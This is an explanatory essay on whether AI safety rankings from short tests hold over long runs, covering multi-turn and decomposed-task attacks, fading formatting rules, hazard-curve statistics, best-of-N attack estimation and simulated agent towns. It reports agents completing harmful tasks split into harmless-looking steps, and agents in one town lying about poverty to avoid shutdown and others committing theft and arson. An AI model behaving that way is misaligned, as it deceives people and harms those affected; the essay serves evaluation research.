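These rates also do not measure cumulative risk. The conversations continued after an unsafe reply, so the figure for depth 101 is the share of replies that are safe at that point, not the share of runs with no unsafe reply up to that point. If a single unsafe reply is enough to cause harm, a buyer needs to know when the first one occurs, which the tables do not show. Salmani and Lewis recommend that evaluators measure the time to the first unsafe response.

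After depth 30 to 40, the classifier judged about half or more of the simulated user's messages safe, yet the assistant's replies kept getting less safe. Salmani and Lewis suggest that the assistant's earlier concessions stay in the conversation and make later ones more likely. They also warn that a mild-looking message can still pursue the harmful goal, so the simulated user may not have eased off.

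In *Unsafer in Many Turns*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a larger shift between models, though over just a few turns. They collected 365 harmful tasks for agents that use tools such as a web browser or a database. Each agent received each task both as one plain instruction and as a sequence of two to seven steps, averaging just over three, that looked harmless individually. All six models completed more of the harmful tasks when the tasks were split into steps, but the increase ranged from 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-v3.2 to 27 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

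Increases this uneven can change how models rank. Combining the published increases with the success rates for each type of attack gives an approximate attack success rate for each model. From single instructions to sequences, the rate rose from 45% to 72% for Sonnet 4.5, from 55% to 78% for Qwen3-Coder, and from about 60% to 71% for Seed-1.6. Seed-1.6 was clearly less safe than Sonnet 4.5 on single instructions but about as safe on sequences. It also went from less safe than Qwen3-Coder to safer, but both gaps are at most about twice their standard errors, so that swap is suggestive at best. GPT-5.2 was the safest of the six models on both single instructions and sequences, and DeepSeek-v3.2 was the least safe on both.

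This effect can't be attributed to length alone, because the single instruction states the harm openly while the sequence hides it. Li, Yu and colleagues partly separated length from disguise in a side experiment on 70 tasks. They lengthened the sequences either by spreading the harmful task over more turns or by inserting simple, unrelated tasks between the original turns. Both methods raised the success rate, spreading more than padding, so some of the effect seems to come from length itself. They tested only Sonnet 4.5, however, so the experiment cannot show whether padding would change the order of models.

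Other work shows that risk rises as runs get longer, but not whether model rankings change. *SafeMT* tested 17 models that accept both images and text on harmful dialogues of varying lengths, and attacks succeeded more often as the number of turns grew. Asif and colleagues count AgentLAB among the first benchmarks for attacks spread over many turns, and they criticize research on such attacks for still commonly reporting only whether the attack eventually succeeded. A single end-of-run result for each model can't show whether the models' ranking reversed during the run.

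### Rules that fade without an attacker

Long deployments mostly involve ordinary work rather than a determined adversary. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested whether models keep following instructions during such work. Twelve models helped to debug a fictional web application. On the second turn, each read a policy containing eight formatting rules. Three required something, such as an incident number in every reply, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. After a set number of turns, between 5 and 25, the user asked for a detailed report on the incident, and a program checked whether the report obeyed each rule. Gamage ran about 30 trials for each model at each length.

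The clearest result came from Mistral Large 3, whose reports avoided bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but always included the incident number. Gemma 4 31B broke no rules in this version of the test. A monitor that checked only for the incident number would have rated the two models equally reliable at turn 25.

Gamage's explanation is that a policy the model reads on turn two gets less of its attention as more text follows. Gamage acknowledges a rival explanation, that the model copies its own earlier replies. Each reply that includes the incident number gives the model an example to copy, but leaving out a bullet point doesn't. Once the model does use a bullet point, it has an example of breaking the policy. The experiment can't fully separate the two explanations. It does suggest that the amount of text matters more than the number of turns, since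 failures rose with the number of tokens and turn depth added almost nothing to the prediction.

The contrast between prohibitions and requirements is less clear in some models. Qwen 3.5 left out the required closing tag in more than half of its reports at every depth, even with no extra text in its context. Nemotron 120B broke all three requirements often at turn 5 and then improved, which produced the clearest change in the models' ranking in any of these studies. The table shows the share of reports that broke at least one of the eight rules.

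| Model | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 120B | 90% | 70% | 63% | 57% | 67% | 40% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 27% | 50% | 67% | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3% | 13% | 13% | 7% | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 27% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Mistral is far more compliant than Nemotron at turn 5 and far less compliant at turn 25. Each figure comes from 30 trials, so chance is very unlikely to explain either gap. Nemotron moves from tenth of the 12 models to fifth. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4 also trade places, but the gap between them could be noise at both turns. At turn 5, Llama failed one of 30 trials and Sonnet failed eight of 50. At turn 25, Llama failed 14 of 30 and Sonnet failed eight of 30.

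Gamage attributes Nemotron's high early failure rate to its erratic compliance with the closing-tag rule, but the model also often broke two other rules early on. At turn 5, it included the closing tag in 43% of its reports, the required opening label in 57% and the incident number in 37%. By turn 25, these figures had risen to 87%, 100% and 100%. Nemotron seems to start badly and then settle down, much like the transplant patients whose risk was concentrated in the first weeks.

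This counts as a safety reversal only if a missing label is as bad as a forbidden bullet point. On the bullet-point rule alone, Nemotron complied in 77% of trials at turn 5 and Mistral in 73%, practically a tie. At turn 25, the figures were 63% and 20%. A buyer who cares only about that rule would therefore see no reversal, because Mistral was not ahead at turn 5.

The reversal also disappears under a small change to the setup. When Gamage added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools to the model's context, about 10,000 tokens, Nemotron broke at least one rule in 87% of trials at both turn 5 and turn 25, while Mistral went from 63% to 87%. Mistral lost its lead but did not fall behind. A deployed agent often has many such descriptions in its context, so this version of the test may be more realistic.

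As with Salmani and Lewis, the rates are for single replies at a given depth, not for first failures. If one breach counts as failing the whole run, Nemotron's later improvement can't undo its earlier failures, and both models would probably fail close to 100% of runs. The swap in ranking matters more to someone who can tolerate some breaches and wants fewer of them late in the job.

Formatting rules are easy to check but are only a stand-in for safety. Gamage argues that a ban on bullet points has the same structure as a ban on revealing passwords, because both appear in the model's instructions and suppress something it might otherwise do. However, Gamage deliberately chose rules that safety training does not reinforce. Developers train models to keep secrets, so a ban on revealing passwords may fade more slowly or not at all. Gamage has not tested this and names it as the next experiment.

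### Hazards with different shapes

Two models' hazards, their risks of failing at each step if they haven't already failed, are much more likely to cross when the models tend to fail at different stages of a run. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) found such differences in a version of the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, a model could take a small reward, which ended the run, or keep waiting for a larger one. The eight models took the small reward in 17.6% of 84,540 runs, and about a third of those failures came at the first step.

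The models followed three different patterns, which the averages obscure. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low, nearly flat hazard throughout. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed mostly in the first two or three steps. For Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral Small, the hazard peaked twice, once at the start and again between steps 14 and 19. A ten-step test would miss the second peak and could make these two models appear to have become reliable.

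Bogdanov and colleagues plot the models' survival curves but do not tabulate them step by step, so readers cannot tell from the published numbers whether any two curves cross. The failure counts give some indication. The team classified the stated reasons behind nearly all the failures, including 15 from GPT-4o-mini and 4,545 from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each model had roughly 10,500 runs if they were spread evenly. With totals that far apart and GPT-4o-mini's hazard low throughout, these two models' curves are very unlikely to cross. A crossing is more likely between GPT-OSS-20B, which had 1,363 classified failures, concentrated early, and Llama-3.1-8B, which had 2,123, many of them late. GPT-OSS could therefore look worse than Llama at step three and better at step 20.

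The shape of a hazard curve depends as much on the prompt as on the model. Bogdanov and colleagues told some models to play a character, and playing a child multiplied the odds of giving in at any step by 8.65 compared with playing an adult. When they removed the characters, most of the early spike disappeared. A model's hazard curve in one setup may therefore poorly predict its curve in another, so a buyer would need to measure it with instructions similar to those of the real job.

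This study measured impatience rather than harm, since taking the small reward was allowed and hurt nobody. Its results show that the shape of the hazard over 20 steps can differ greatly between models, but not that dangerous behavior follows the same shapes. *Helpful to a Fault* applies the same kind of analysis to a more serious failure, helping with an illicit task. It estimates the time until an agent first helps and how the hazard differs between the languages an attacker might use. Similar curves for each model, with the numbers published at every step, would show much more directly whether safety rankings from short runs hold up in longer ones.

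### Token budgets and capability rankings

Researchers have tested what models can do over much longer runs than they have tested whether models behave safely. The capability results are still relevant to safety because some safety failures take skill. For example, an agent that breaks into a network has to be both willing and able to do it.

*Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) compares several models at different token budgets, meaning limits on how much text they may generate. It finds that their performance curves cross, so a model that beats another at one budget can lose to it at a different one. The paper concludes that a benchmark has a ranking for each budget rather than a single ranking. It also finds that models sometimes "overthink" and do worse on a question when they have more room to reason, and that this depends mainly on the model rather than the question.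 This may help explain the reversals, since two models can easily change order if extra reasoning helps one and hurts the other.

In much longer runs, by contrast, newer models gain more from a larger token budget than older ones do, according to *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). This widens existing gaps, but AISI does not report that the overall order flips. AISI estimates how long a cybersecurity task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model's chance of success drops below 80%. When the budget went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, this length rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours for one recent model, and from about 2 hours to about 14 at the frontier. The gap between them therefore grew from about 80 minutes to 10 hours, although the ratio rose only from 3 to 3.5.

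The ranking changes on some individual tasks. AISI notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. For a buyer whose work resembles those tasks, the model ranked higher overall could be the wrong choice, whatever the budget.

How much the token budget matters also varies by subject. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), AISI's full technical study, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens on a set of 12 hard mathematics problems raised scores by about 12 percentage points on average. On a software engineering benchmark whose usual limit was already about 16 million tokens, raising it to 30 million added only 0.3 points. On the mathematics problems, the two oldest models leveled off earlier while later ones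 generally kept improving, so a low limit would hide part of the difference between them.

These curves cannot fall, because McFadyen and colleagues give credit if any answer during a run is correct. When they counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on a set of medical questions, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Someone who will use a model's final answer needs the score based on the last answer, which may rank models differently from the score based on the best answer.

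A test that is too short can also fail to separate models, just as BLINDSPOT's single-turn test could not rank the five safest models. AISI found that many earlier models soon stopped benefiting from extra tokens in cybersecurity tests, so small token budgets were enough to test them. Newer models can benefit from budgets 10 to 50 times larger. AISI's simulated network attack, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens and counted only completed attacks would have given every model a score of zero.

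## Whether long-run risk can be projected from short runs

Few evaluators can run every model for a week. The alternative is to run short tests, fit a curve to the failures and extend it to the length of the deployment. Short tests measure the height of the curve fairly well, but they measure its bend badly, and how two models rank far beyond the length of the test depends mostly on how each curve bends. Differences between scenarios can also make the projection wrong, even when the short-run data are perfect.

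### Extending a fitted curve

A common choice is the Weibull curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k).

The scale s sets how quickly runs fail overall, and the shape k sets how the hazard changes as a run goes on. The hazard is constant when k = 1, falls when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1.

Any two Weibull cumulative risk curves with different shapes cross exactly once. The cumulative hazard is H(t) = (t/s)^k, where k is the shape and s is the scale, so ln H(t) = k ln t − k ln s. Plotted against ln t, this is a straight line with slope k, and lines with different slopes must cross. The model with the smaller k has the higher cumulative risk before the crossing and the lower risk after it. Fitting a separate shape for each model therefore assumes that the ranking reverses at some horizon, and the data determine only when, whereas fitting one shape for all models assumes that it never reverses.

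Suppose two models fail in 4% and 8% of ten-hour runs. These rates are close to the scores of Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon in Gray Swan's ranking, but the run length is invented. At hour ten, the accumulated hazards differ by a factor of 2.04. If the safer model's shape parameter is larger than the other's by d, the accumulated hazards cross at 10 × 2.04^(1/d) hours.

| Difference in shape, d | Ranking reverses at |
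|---|---|
| 0 or less | never after hour 10 |
| 0.2 | about 356 hours |
| 0.4 | about 60 hours |
| 0.6 | about 33 hours |

Ten-hour runs give a poor estimate of d because the only information about shape comes from the timing of failures within those ten hours. Running each model 200 times would produce about 8 failures for one and 16 for the other. For shapes near 1, the standard error of each model's estimated shape is roughly one over the square root of its number of failures, so the standard error of d would be about 0.43. One set of results could be compatible with every row of the table. Cutting the standard error to 0.1 would take about 3,750 independent runs of each model, and even then a reversal at 356 hours would be hard to distinguish from no reversal.

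All this assumes that the Weibull form is right. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measured how often AI agents completed tasks of increasing length across 10,664 runs, and compared three forms of curve. A geometric curve, which has the same chance of failure at every step, fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The other eight had a threshold or cliff, where strong models stayed near-perfect up to some critical length and then failed. A test that stops before a cliff cannot predict what happens after it, because it contains hardly any failures to fit. The kind of task also affected the decline almost as much as the model did, so a curve fitted to one kind of work may not suit another.

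### How frailty makes group hazards cross

Frailty, meaning hidden differences in risk between runs or scenarios that look alike, can reverse a ranking without any model's behavior changing over time.

Suppose model A has a hazard of 0.02 per hour in every scenario. Model B has a hazard of 0.10 in half of the scenarios and 0.001 in the rest. Every one of these hazards stays constant for as long as the run lasts. B's survival curve over all scenarios is the average of two curves,

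S(t) = ½ exp(−0.1t) + ½ exp(−0.001t).

| Hour | Hazard, A | Hazard, B | Share of B's surviving runs in its risky scenarios | Cumulative risk, A | Cumulative risk, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.051 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.028 | 27% | 18% | 32% |
| 14.5 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 19% | 25% | 39% |
| 24 | 0.02 | 0.009 | 9% | 38% | 47% |
| 35 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 3% | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.001 | under 0.1% | 86% | 55% |
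| 168 | 0.02 | 0.001 | under 0.1% | 97% | 58% |

B's runs in the risky scenarios fail early, so its remaining runs come increasingly from the safe scenarios. The group hazards cross at about 14.5 hours and the survival curves cross at about 35 hours. Hidden subgroups also made the survival curves cross in IPASS, the lung cancer trial.

Fitting a curve to the first ten hours would not reveal this. A Weibull curve drawn through B's exact survival at hours five and ten has a shape of 0.80. It gives B a 91% risk at 100 hours, when the true figure is 55%, and places the reversal at about 280 hours instead of 35. These errors come from the form of the curve, since the calculation has no sampling error.

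An evaluator can avoid the mistake with a ten-hour test by running each scenario several times and tabulating the scenarios separately. B would fail in 63% of runs in a risky scenario and 1% in a safe one. The evaluator could project B's curve correctly from those two rates if the hazard within each scenario stays constant after hour ten, which a ten-hour test cannot check. The separate rates are also more useful for choosing a model. For a run of any length, a buyer whose work resembles B's risky scenarios should pick A and a buyer whose work resembles the safe ones should pick B, so neither needs to know when the curves cross.

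Some frailty is likely in any test with varied scenarios. *Measuring and modeling interventions in aging* reports that even genetically identical laboratory animals kept in controlled conditions fall into groups that age differently, and that these differences progressively slow the rise of the animals' overall hazard. Copies of an AI model differ less than these animals do, but the scenarios they face still vary. *Survival Models on Unobserved Heterogeneity and their Applications* reports that researchers have also used frailty to explain why death rates in different human populations sometimes cross unexpectedly.

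### Why comparing survivors misleads

Running A for 15 hours and then handing the work to B would be a bad decision, even though the table shows a lower hazard for B by then. B's hazard of 0.02 applies to the runs that B itself had already survived. A fails equally often in all scenarios, so half of A's surviving runs at hour 15 are still in scenarios that are dangerous for B. B's hazard on these runs would start at about 0.05.

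Randomization makes two groups alike only at the start, so a hazard ratio among survivors can drift toward 1 or below it even when the treatment is harmful throughout. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán made this general argument in an influential 2010 commentary, which Abrahamowicz and colleagues restate and test. His example was the Women's Health Initiative trial, where hormones may have looked protective in later years only because the most susceptible women taking them had already had heart attacks. *The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized using structural causal models* describes this as a loss of randomization over time that comes from looking only at survivors.

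The drift can be large even if the treatment has the same relative effect on everyone. In an example in *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation*, a treatment halves the hazard from 0.5 to 0.25 in one half of the population and from 0.1 to 0.05 in the other. The hazard ratio for the whole population starts at 0.5 and rises to about 0.70 by time 5, so the treatment appears to be wearing off.

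The hazard ratio can also drift away from 1. Dumas and Stensrud (2025), in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, imagine a breast cancer trial in which half the patients have tumors that respond to hormone-blocking treatment. Treatment lowers their yearly hazard from 0.05 to 0.025. The other half have a yearly hazard of 0.10 with or without treatment. Among all patients, the hazard ratio is 0.83 in the first year and about 0.78 in the fifth, so the treatment seems to work better with time. This example shows that unmeasured susceptibility can produce a benefit that grows during follow-up. Abrahamowicz and colleagues write that it cannot, which is true in their simulations, where the treatment has the same relative effect on everyone, but not in general.

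In medicine, this may matter less in practice than Hernán feared. Abrahamowicz and colleagues simulated the Women's Health Initiative trial with a true hazard ratio of 1.81 and a hidden trait that multiplied the hazard by 25. The overall ratio fell as low as the real trial's 1.24 in only one of 6,000 simulated trials, and the final-period ratio never fell to the reported 0.70. When fewer than 15% of participants had an event, even a trait that multiplied the hazard tenfold weakened the yearly estimates by at most 18%, because too few people had left the groups to change their makeup much.

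These simulations should be less reassuring for AI tests. Abrahamowicz and colleagues call a fifteenfold difference in risk almost unheard of in epidemiology. If a model always cheats in one scenario and never in another, its risk differs between them by far more than that, and its overall failure rate can still be low.

Dumas and Stensrud recommend comparing survival curves instead, because these include everyone who started. In the worked example, B has a lower cumulative risk than A at 100 hours for this mix of scenarios. That is useful to know, but it does not mean that B becomes safer as it works.

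### Whether AI agents' hazards fall during a task

The most developed attempt to fit survival curves to AI agents deals with task completion rather than safety. The evaluation group METR timed skilled people on software tasks and measured how often models completed the same tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports each model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

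Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a constant hazard, meaning a fixed chance of failure per unit of task length, could explain the results. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so a model that completes 50% of one-hour tasks completes 25% of two-hour tasks. Forethought's version of the essay gives a reason to expect this pattern if a task is a series of steps and failing any of them ends the attempt, because longer tasks have more steps. Ord measured length in human working time, not the time the agent took, and called the evidence "merely suggestive".

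If every model had a constant hazard, their hazards would be proportional and short tests would be enough to rank them. METR's figures don't fit a constant hazard well. The task length at which models succeed 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than the length at which they succeed 50% of the time, while a constant hazard would make it only 3.1 times shorter. A Weibull curve needs a shape parameter between about 0.6 and 0.8 to give ratios of four to six.

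In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found shape parameters below 1 for every model. This persuaded Ord to drop the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published the next month. The models' shapes clustered around 0.6 and barely changed as models improved, while the human shape was about 0.37. If these estimates are right, models that share a shape would rank in the same order at every task length, because their success curves never cross. A human would do worse than a model with the same 50% horizon on very short tasks and better on very long ones.

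Ord also pointed out how little one can infer from the data about high reliability. METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, and the two are similar over most of the range. But the Weibull's 99% horizon, the task length at which a model should succeed 99% of the time, is one-twentieth as long. METR could not confidently measure even the 95% horizon. Safety evaluators mostly care about failure rates of a few percent or less, where the two curves differ most.

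### What the task data can identify

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that neither curve can establish that a hazard falls during a task. In METR's data each task has one length, so the long tasks are different tasks from the short ones. A curve drawn through them mixes changes in risk within a task with differences between tasks. Ord had noted in a footnote to the 2025 essay that averaging over tasks of different difficulty would make a constant hazard look as if it fell, and Zhao worked out the exact effect on the curves.

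METR's curve for a model is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is human working time, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness. If β is at most 1, Zhao's first result is that S(t) is an average of constant-hazard curves, exp(−λt), with a different λ for different tasks. This is model B's curve again, with a whole range of hazards in place of two. It follows that every single task could have a constant hazard even though the combined curve appears to have a falling one. There is an easy check for this case, because β is at most 1 exactly when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. METR's ratios of four to six fall in that range.

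Zhao's next result allows the hazard within a task to change. Suppose that the chance of completing task i is

p = exp(−Z (t/s)^k),

where Z is the task's difficulty and k is the shape of the hazard within a task. Some distribution of difficulty will then produce METR's curve if and only if k ≥ β. The same holds for a Weibull curve, with its fitted shape in place of β. A fitted shape of 0.6 therefore shows only that the true shape is 0.6 or more, which leaves falling, constant and rising hazards all possible. When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard and varied difficulty, the fitted Weibull shape came out at 0.53.

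Running each task more than once provides some of the missing information. If a run succeeds with probability p, two independent runs both succeed with probability p². Squaring p doubles the accumulated hazard, and for a Weibull hazard that has the same effect as multiplying the task's length by 2^(1/k). The chance that two runs of a task both succeed is therefore

m(t) = S(2^(1/k) t).

The curve for two successes is the curve for one success, shifted along the time axis by an amount that depends on k. The table applies this to tasks at a model's 50% horizon when β is 0.8.

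| Within-task hazard | One run succeeds | Two runs both succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.8) | 50% | 33% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 50% | 36% |
| Rising (k = 2) | 50% | 43% |

With an overall success rate of 50%, two runs of the same task would both succeed 25% of the time if all the tasks were equally hard, and they would both succeed 50% of the time if every task were either always or never solved. More agreement between runs therefore means tasks differ more in difficulty. Those differences flatten the combined curve, so the hazard within each task must rise more steeply to produce the curve METR observed.

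Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian, who found that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were unanimous, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Another analyst found that the 50% horizon for succeeding four times out of four was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for succeeding once. In Zhao's model, a constant hazard would make that horizon four times shorter.

Zhao reanalyzed two releases of METR's data and found no confidence interval in the main analyses that clearly indicated a falling hazard. When Zhao compared runs launched at different times, the intervals indicated a rising hazard for the five most capable models in the older release, and for three of the five capable models in the newer release for which this comparison was possible. But this finding is fragile, because none of the ten most capable models showed a clear rise when Zhao kept only the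 newer release's tasks that people had actually been timed on.

The conclusion about whether the hazard rises or falls also depends on two assumptions that METR's data cannot confirm. The first is that repeated runs of the same task are independent. If runs launched together fail together, perhaps because they share a faulty server, their results will match too often and the hazard will seem to rise when it doesn't. The second is that the mix of easy and hard tasks stays the same as tasks get longer. The conclusion does not require the Weibull form, but Zhao's estimates still depend on METR's log-logistic curve being right.

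The hardest condition to meet is the *prefix assumption*, that the first part of a long task is as hard as the same part given as a whole task. Let P(j | c) be the chance that a run is still correct after step j of a version of the task with c steps. Completion records give only P(c | c), the chance of finishing each version. Suppose a model finishes the 24-step version 90% of the time and the 48-step version 50%. The later steps may be riskier, or the model may do worse on the first 24 steps when given all 48. Zhao proved that if the chance of finishing falls with length, a single survival curve can always fit the results, as if each short task were the opening of the longer one. In that case, no analysis of completion results alone can show that the assumption is false. The assumption did fail on a synthetic task that Zhao gave to two models at paired lengths, where both models did worse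 on the shared early steps in the longer version.

It is therefore still unclear whether agents' hazards rise or fall, even for ordinary task failure, where there are data from tens of thousands of runs. Harmful behavior could follow another pattern, since an agent can complete its task and do something forbidden along the way. Safety testers have an advantage if they record when in a run the first violation occurred, because they can then see the survival curve directly up to the end of the test. They need the prefix assumption only if they combine short and long tasks into one curve.

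### Repeated attempts at the same request

Projection has worked much better for repeated sampling, in which an attacker makes the same harmful request many times and needs only one success, so the horizon is the number of separate attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) present their method, SABER, in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They measured the share of 159 harmful requests on which an attack succeeded at least once in N attempts.

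Rankings of attack methods can also reverse as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method had a lower success rate than another on a single attempt but a higher one by 15 attempts. By 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the other method.

To explain this, Feng and colleagues assume that each request has its own fixed chance of success per attempt and that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β (this β is unrelated to METR's). For large N, the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded is then approximately

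1 − C·N^(−α), with C = Γ(α+β)/Γ(β),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The remaining share shrinks as a power of N, and α sets how fast. A small α means that many requests have a chance of success close to zero, so progress is slow. (In one passage Feng and colleagues write that a small α makes risk grow rapidly, but their formula implies the opposite.) As with Weibull shapes, two methods with different values of α must eventually settle into an order that the first attempt does not determine.

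For example, a method with α = 0.3 and β = 0.7 succeeds on 30% of first attempts, and one with α = 1 and β = 4 succeeds on 20%. The first method stays ahead through four attempts but falls behind at the fifth, because its successes are concentrated on easy requests and repeating an easy request adds little.

The law predicted well when extrapolated tenfold. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to estimate the success rate at 1,000 attempts. Their estimates were off by 1.7 percentage points on average across 12 combinations of attack, model and automatic judge, and by about 6 points at most. A simpler method was off by 12 points on average. It took each request's observed success rate as exact, so it assumed that a request that failed in all 100 attempts would never succeed.

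These are good results for a tenfold projection, but projecting much further depends on requests whose success rates are too low to measure in 100 attempts. A request with a one in 10,000 chance of success will almost always show no successes in 100 attempts, just like a request that can never succeed. Over 100,000 attempts, however, the first will almost certainly succeed at least once. Feng and colleagues offer a version of the law in which a share π of requests never succeeds, so that risk levels off at 1 − π instead of approaching 100%. The fitted values also come from one set of requests, one attack, one model and one judge, and Feng and colleagues warn that they may change if the requests do.

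The reversal requires repeated attempts at the *same* request. If each attempt uses a new request drawn at random, only the average chance of success matters, and Feng and colleagues derive the risk as 1 − (β/(α+β))^N. In the example above, the method that succeeds on 30% of first attempts would then stay ahead over any number of attempts. Similarly, if two AI models do a long series of short, unrelated jobs, the one with the lower average failure rate per job has the lower risk over any number of jobs, provided the test scenarios are representative and nothing carries over from one job to the next.

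### Bounds instead of projections

A more cautious approach is to estimate the minimum time a model will stay safe. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, define the time to an unsafe sample as the number of responses a model generates to a prompt up to and including the first unsafe one. For each new prompt they compute a number L, with a target probability of 90% that the first unsafe response comes no earlier than response L.

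They first train a statistical model to predict this time from the prompt. Its predictions may be poor, so they correct them using a separate set of calibration prompts. For each prompt, they fix in advance how many responses to generate, then check how often the unsafe response came before the predicted bound. They give extra weight to prompts that were unlikely to receive enough samples, to make up for similar prompts that received too few. They then choose the least cautious setting that keeps the estimated share of such misses at or below 10%. However bad the original predictions were, the guarantee then holds with high probability, up to a margin of error that shrinks with more calibration prompts.

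Unlike SABER, this method allows any dependence between successive responses to a prompt, including cases where an earlier response makes a later one more dangerous. But it requires new prompts to come from the same distribution as the old ones. The 90% figure is an average over all prompts, so a buyer who picks out the prompts with the highest bounds can't assume that 90% of those bounds will hold.

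Davidov and colleagues tested the method on about 30 million responses from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and used an automatic classifier to label toxic responses. In their preferred version, the bound cannot exceed a cap tied to how many responses they can generate, which was under 2,400 per prompt, so it doesn't cover anything beyond the lengths they sampled. For long agent runs, the equivalent would be a lower bound on the hours before the first violation, and some calibration runs would have to last at least that long.

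A model with a higher bound is not necessarily safer over a long deployment. In the frailty example, 10% of A's runs have failed by 5.3 hours and 10% of B's by 2.2 hours. Perfect 90% bounds on a randomly chosen scenario would therefore be higher for A, although B has the lower cumulative risk after 35 hours.

### Many attempts and one long run

A thousand separate attempts are not equivalent to one run of a thousand turns, because each attempt starts from the same state and nothing that went wrong in the last one carries over. In a long run, the model's context fills up, its notes accumulate, and earlier mistakes or concessions remain and can influence what it does next. The models Gamage tested broke more of their formatting rules as the context grew, an effect that restarting the conversation each time would have hidden.

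A statistical model that assumes independent attempts cannot represent this kind of deterioration. In Feng and colleagues' model, after n failed attempts at a request, the next attempt succeeds with probability α/(α+β+n). This probability can only fall as n grows, because each failure is further evidence that the request is unlikely to succeed. No choice of α and β can produce the late peak that Bogdanov and colleagues saw in Llama-3.1-8B between steps 14 and 19, or a sudden failure at some critical length. Fitting such a formula to the early turns of a long run would therefore always predict a declining hazard, even for a language model about to get worse.

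## Choosing the failure, the clock and the summary measure

Two evaluators can observe the same complete runs, with no need to extrapolate, and still rank the models in opposite orders. This can happen if they count different events as failures, measure time in different units or summarize the same failure curves with different statistics.

These choices matter a great deal in an experiment that the AI company Emergence AI ran in 2026 with five simulated towns. Ten agents lived in each town for 15 days. Every town had the same roles, tools and rules, including bans on theft, violence and arson. Agents needed credits to recharge their energy, and they died if it ran out. Four of the towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth ran on a mixture of all four. The crime counts below come from *Emergence World*, the company's first report on the project. The other figures come from a fuller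 paper with the same short title by Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026).

| Town | Crimes | Confirmed lies | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 18 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 5 | 10 |
| Mixed | 352 | 12 | 3 |

The Claude town had the fewest crimes and the most confirmed lies. The GPT-5-mini town did well on both measures, but all its agents died within seven days.

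These results are not good evidence about which model to buy. Emergence AI ran each town several times but published figures for only one representative run, and Akkil and colleagues do not claim to rank the models. Agents in a town react to one another, so each row is closer to one observation than to ten independent ones.

### What counts as a failure

The crimes in the table are punches, thefts and fires. Agents could commit them only through dedicated tools, so the simulation logged each one. It had no such log of lies, so Akkil and colleagues had a model flag possible lies in everything the agents said and wrote, then checked the flags against the town's records. All 18 confirmed lies in the Claude town were false claims of poverty, typically from agents that still had credits but begged for one to avoid shutting down.

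The unit of counting also matters, because a plea to five agents counted as five lies. The Claude town had 29 flags, including 11 from openly declared experiments with false claims. Akkil and colleagues estimate that the 29 flags came from about six episodes. Counting episodes would bring the Claude town much closer to the Gemini and Grok towns.

An evaluator must also decide whether to count unsafe attempts that fail. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 356 tasks with real tools such as a web browser and a file system. A script checked for harm such as a deleted file or a leaked document. A separate model read each run and also counted unsafe attempts that failed.

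| Model | Unsafe runs, including attempts | Unsafe runs, actual harm only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 33% |
| o3-mini | 73% | 32% |

Of the seven models, o3-mini had the highest rate on the first measure and the lowest on the second, where four others were within a point of it. Skill probably explains the difference, since weaker models may attempt more harm but complete less of it. The script also misses harmful content that doesn't change anything on the computer. For a long deployment, attempts may be the better warning, because an agent that keeps trying has more chances to succeed.

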